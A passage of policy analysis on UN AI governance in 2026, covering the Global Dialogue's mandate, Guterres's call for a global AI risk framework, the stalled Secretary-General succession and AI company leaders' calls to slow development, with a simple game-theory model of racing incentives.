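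Participants in the Brookings discussion also claimed that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, while the Scientific Panel has one for three years. The resolution supports neither claim. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually". It named host events only for 2026 and 2027, which may explain the misunderstanding, but it introduced them with the word "initially". Three years is the term of the Panel's members, not of the Panel itself. The last paragraph of the resolution allows the Assembly to reconsider both bodies during the Compact review but does not require a decision.

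If governments decide nothing at the review, the yearly meeting should continue, though somebody would have to find a host event and donors. Because the meetings alternate between cities, the third Dialogue would be in Geneva in 2028. A majority could also use the review to expand the Dialogue, turn it into a negotiation or close it. Williams and Cha therefore have a strong reason to bring some agreed text to the review. Otherwise, governments that doubt the Dialogue's value could point to two meetings without a result. The same pressure may tempt Williams and Cha to accept a weak text.

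### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Guterres has become more demanding since July. On 16 September, after several AI companies' leaders called for slower development, he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, he gave governments a year to work out a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. AFP quotes this request, but the UN's own report, which allAfrica reprints, quotes him the same day as asking governments only to "begin discussions" on the framework. A government that wants to do little can therefore respond to his request just by starting talks.

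The framework would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can apply the framework.

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other's problems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He told the Security Council the next day that countries must use the Dialogue and the Panel to build this cooperation.

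Guterres's deadline fits the UN calendar fairly well, because the Compact review could take place in the same autumn and governments could include parts of the framework in their common understandings. But his call gives nobody a mandate to negotiate. Only governments can do that, and he will not be in office to press them. Some parts of the framework would also be harder to agree on than others. Governments could adopt common approaches to testing by coordinating with each other, but independent oversight of advanced models would require consent from the countries where the developers are.

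Two leaders at the Bridgetown summit suggested how other countries might obtain that consent. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can enter markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed it. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed.

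Both proposals resemble the rule that made aviation standards effective, which lets a country refuse foreign planes that do not meet the minimum. A company could easily give up the market in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but it would find it harder to give up 18 countries at once, particularly if several are in the European Union. The Paris Call does not yet contain such a condition, and its promises are too loose to serve as an entry requirement. If the signatories tightened them, rules could begin in a smaller group and spread through the Dialogue to countries that had no part in writing them. Supporters of the Dialogue usually have the opposite order in mind, with discussion among all countries coming first.

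### The change of Secretary-General

The UN may enter 2027 without a new leader. The Security Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of its five permanent members can veto the choice. Eight secret ballots had failed by 19 November, and officials were preparing for an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term (The Straits Times, *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls*, 2026). On 4 December eight candidates were still under consideration (Arab News, *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). The next day Guterres blamed divisions between the great powers, which had left the Council "in itself paralysed" (Global Issues, *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election*, 2026).

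The delay need not stop the second Dialogue. The President of the General Assembly has already appointed the Co-Chairs, who choose the topics and lead the consultations. The Secretary-General provides staff, raises money and draws up the list of candidates for the Panel, whose current members serve until 2029. An acting Secretary-General could do most of this.

The initiatives that Guterres announced himself are more vulnerable. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the child safety pledge, the capacity-building network, the Global Fund for AI and the environmental initiative, and argues that building on them will be a key task for the next Secretary-General. The network already has member centres and will probably survive. The fund still needs donors, and an acting chief with a short term would have trouble persuading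 them. The framework on AI risks is also vulnerable. Guterres said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly "to maintain control of our world", but a successor who needs American and Chinese votes may prefer to start with something less divisive.

The deadlock also shows that a body with binding powers can fail to agree. The Security Council has only 15 members and can adopt decisions that all UN members must follow, yet in early December, less than four weeks before a long-known deadline, it had still not agreed on one person. Binding powers make an agreement more valuable, but they also give governments more reason to block one they dislike. The lack of such powers may therefore make it easier for Williams and Cha to get a text agreed, but not to get one that changes what anyone does.

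### Company leaders who want to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to go ahead at full speed, AFP reports. Brad Smith of Microsoft took a position in between, telling the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but should also spread faster, especially in the Global South.

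The calls weaken one argument against international rules, that only people who know little about AI want them. Whether a forum can help depends on why the companies do not slow down on their own. Suppose two developers each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, the other gets nothing. Suppose also that the one racing alone gets 4 points. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so without enforcement neither has much reason to rely on the other's promise to slow down.

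If a developer gets only 2 points for racing while the other slows down, perhaps because governments would ban a dangerous model or its customers would sue, each developer prefers to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In this case, a forum without binding powers can make a difference by helping governments agree on what counts as slowing down and what information companies must share.

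The public statements do not show which case is closer to the truth, because a leader who would keep racing in secret has as much reason to call for a slowdown as one who sincerely wants it. Huang and Zuckerberg evidently see larger gains from speed, and Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips. An American company is also unlikely to trust a slowdown that its Chinese competitors do not join.

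Outsiders would also have to check that a slowdown was real, which is the problem Guterres raised in September. They would need information about computing power, training runs and unreleased models. At the Dialogue, governments could agree on what to check and on a format for the results. But inspectors would need permission from the US and Chinese governments, and probably a separate agreement between the two.
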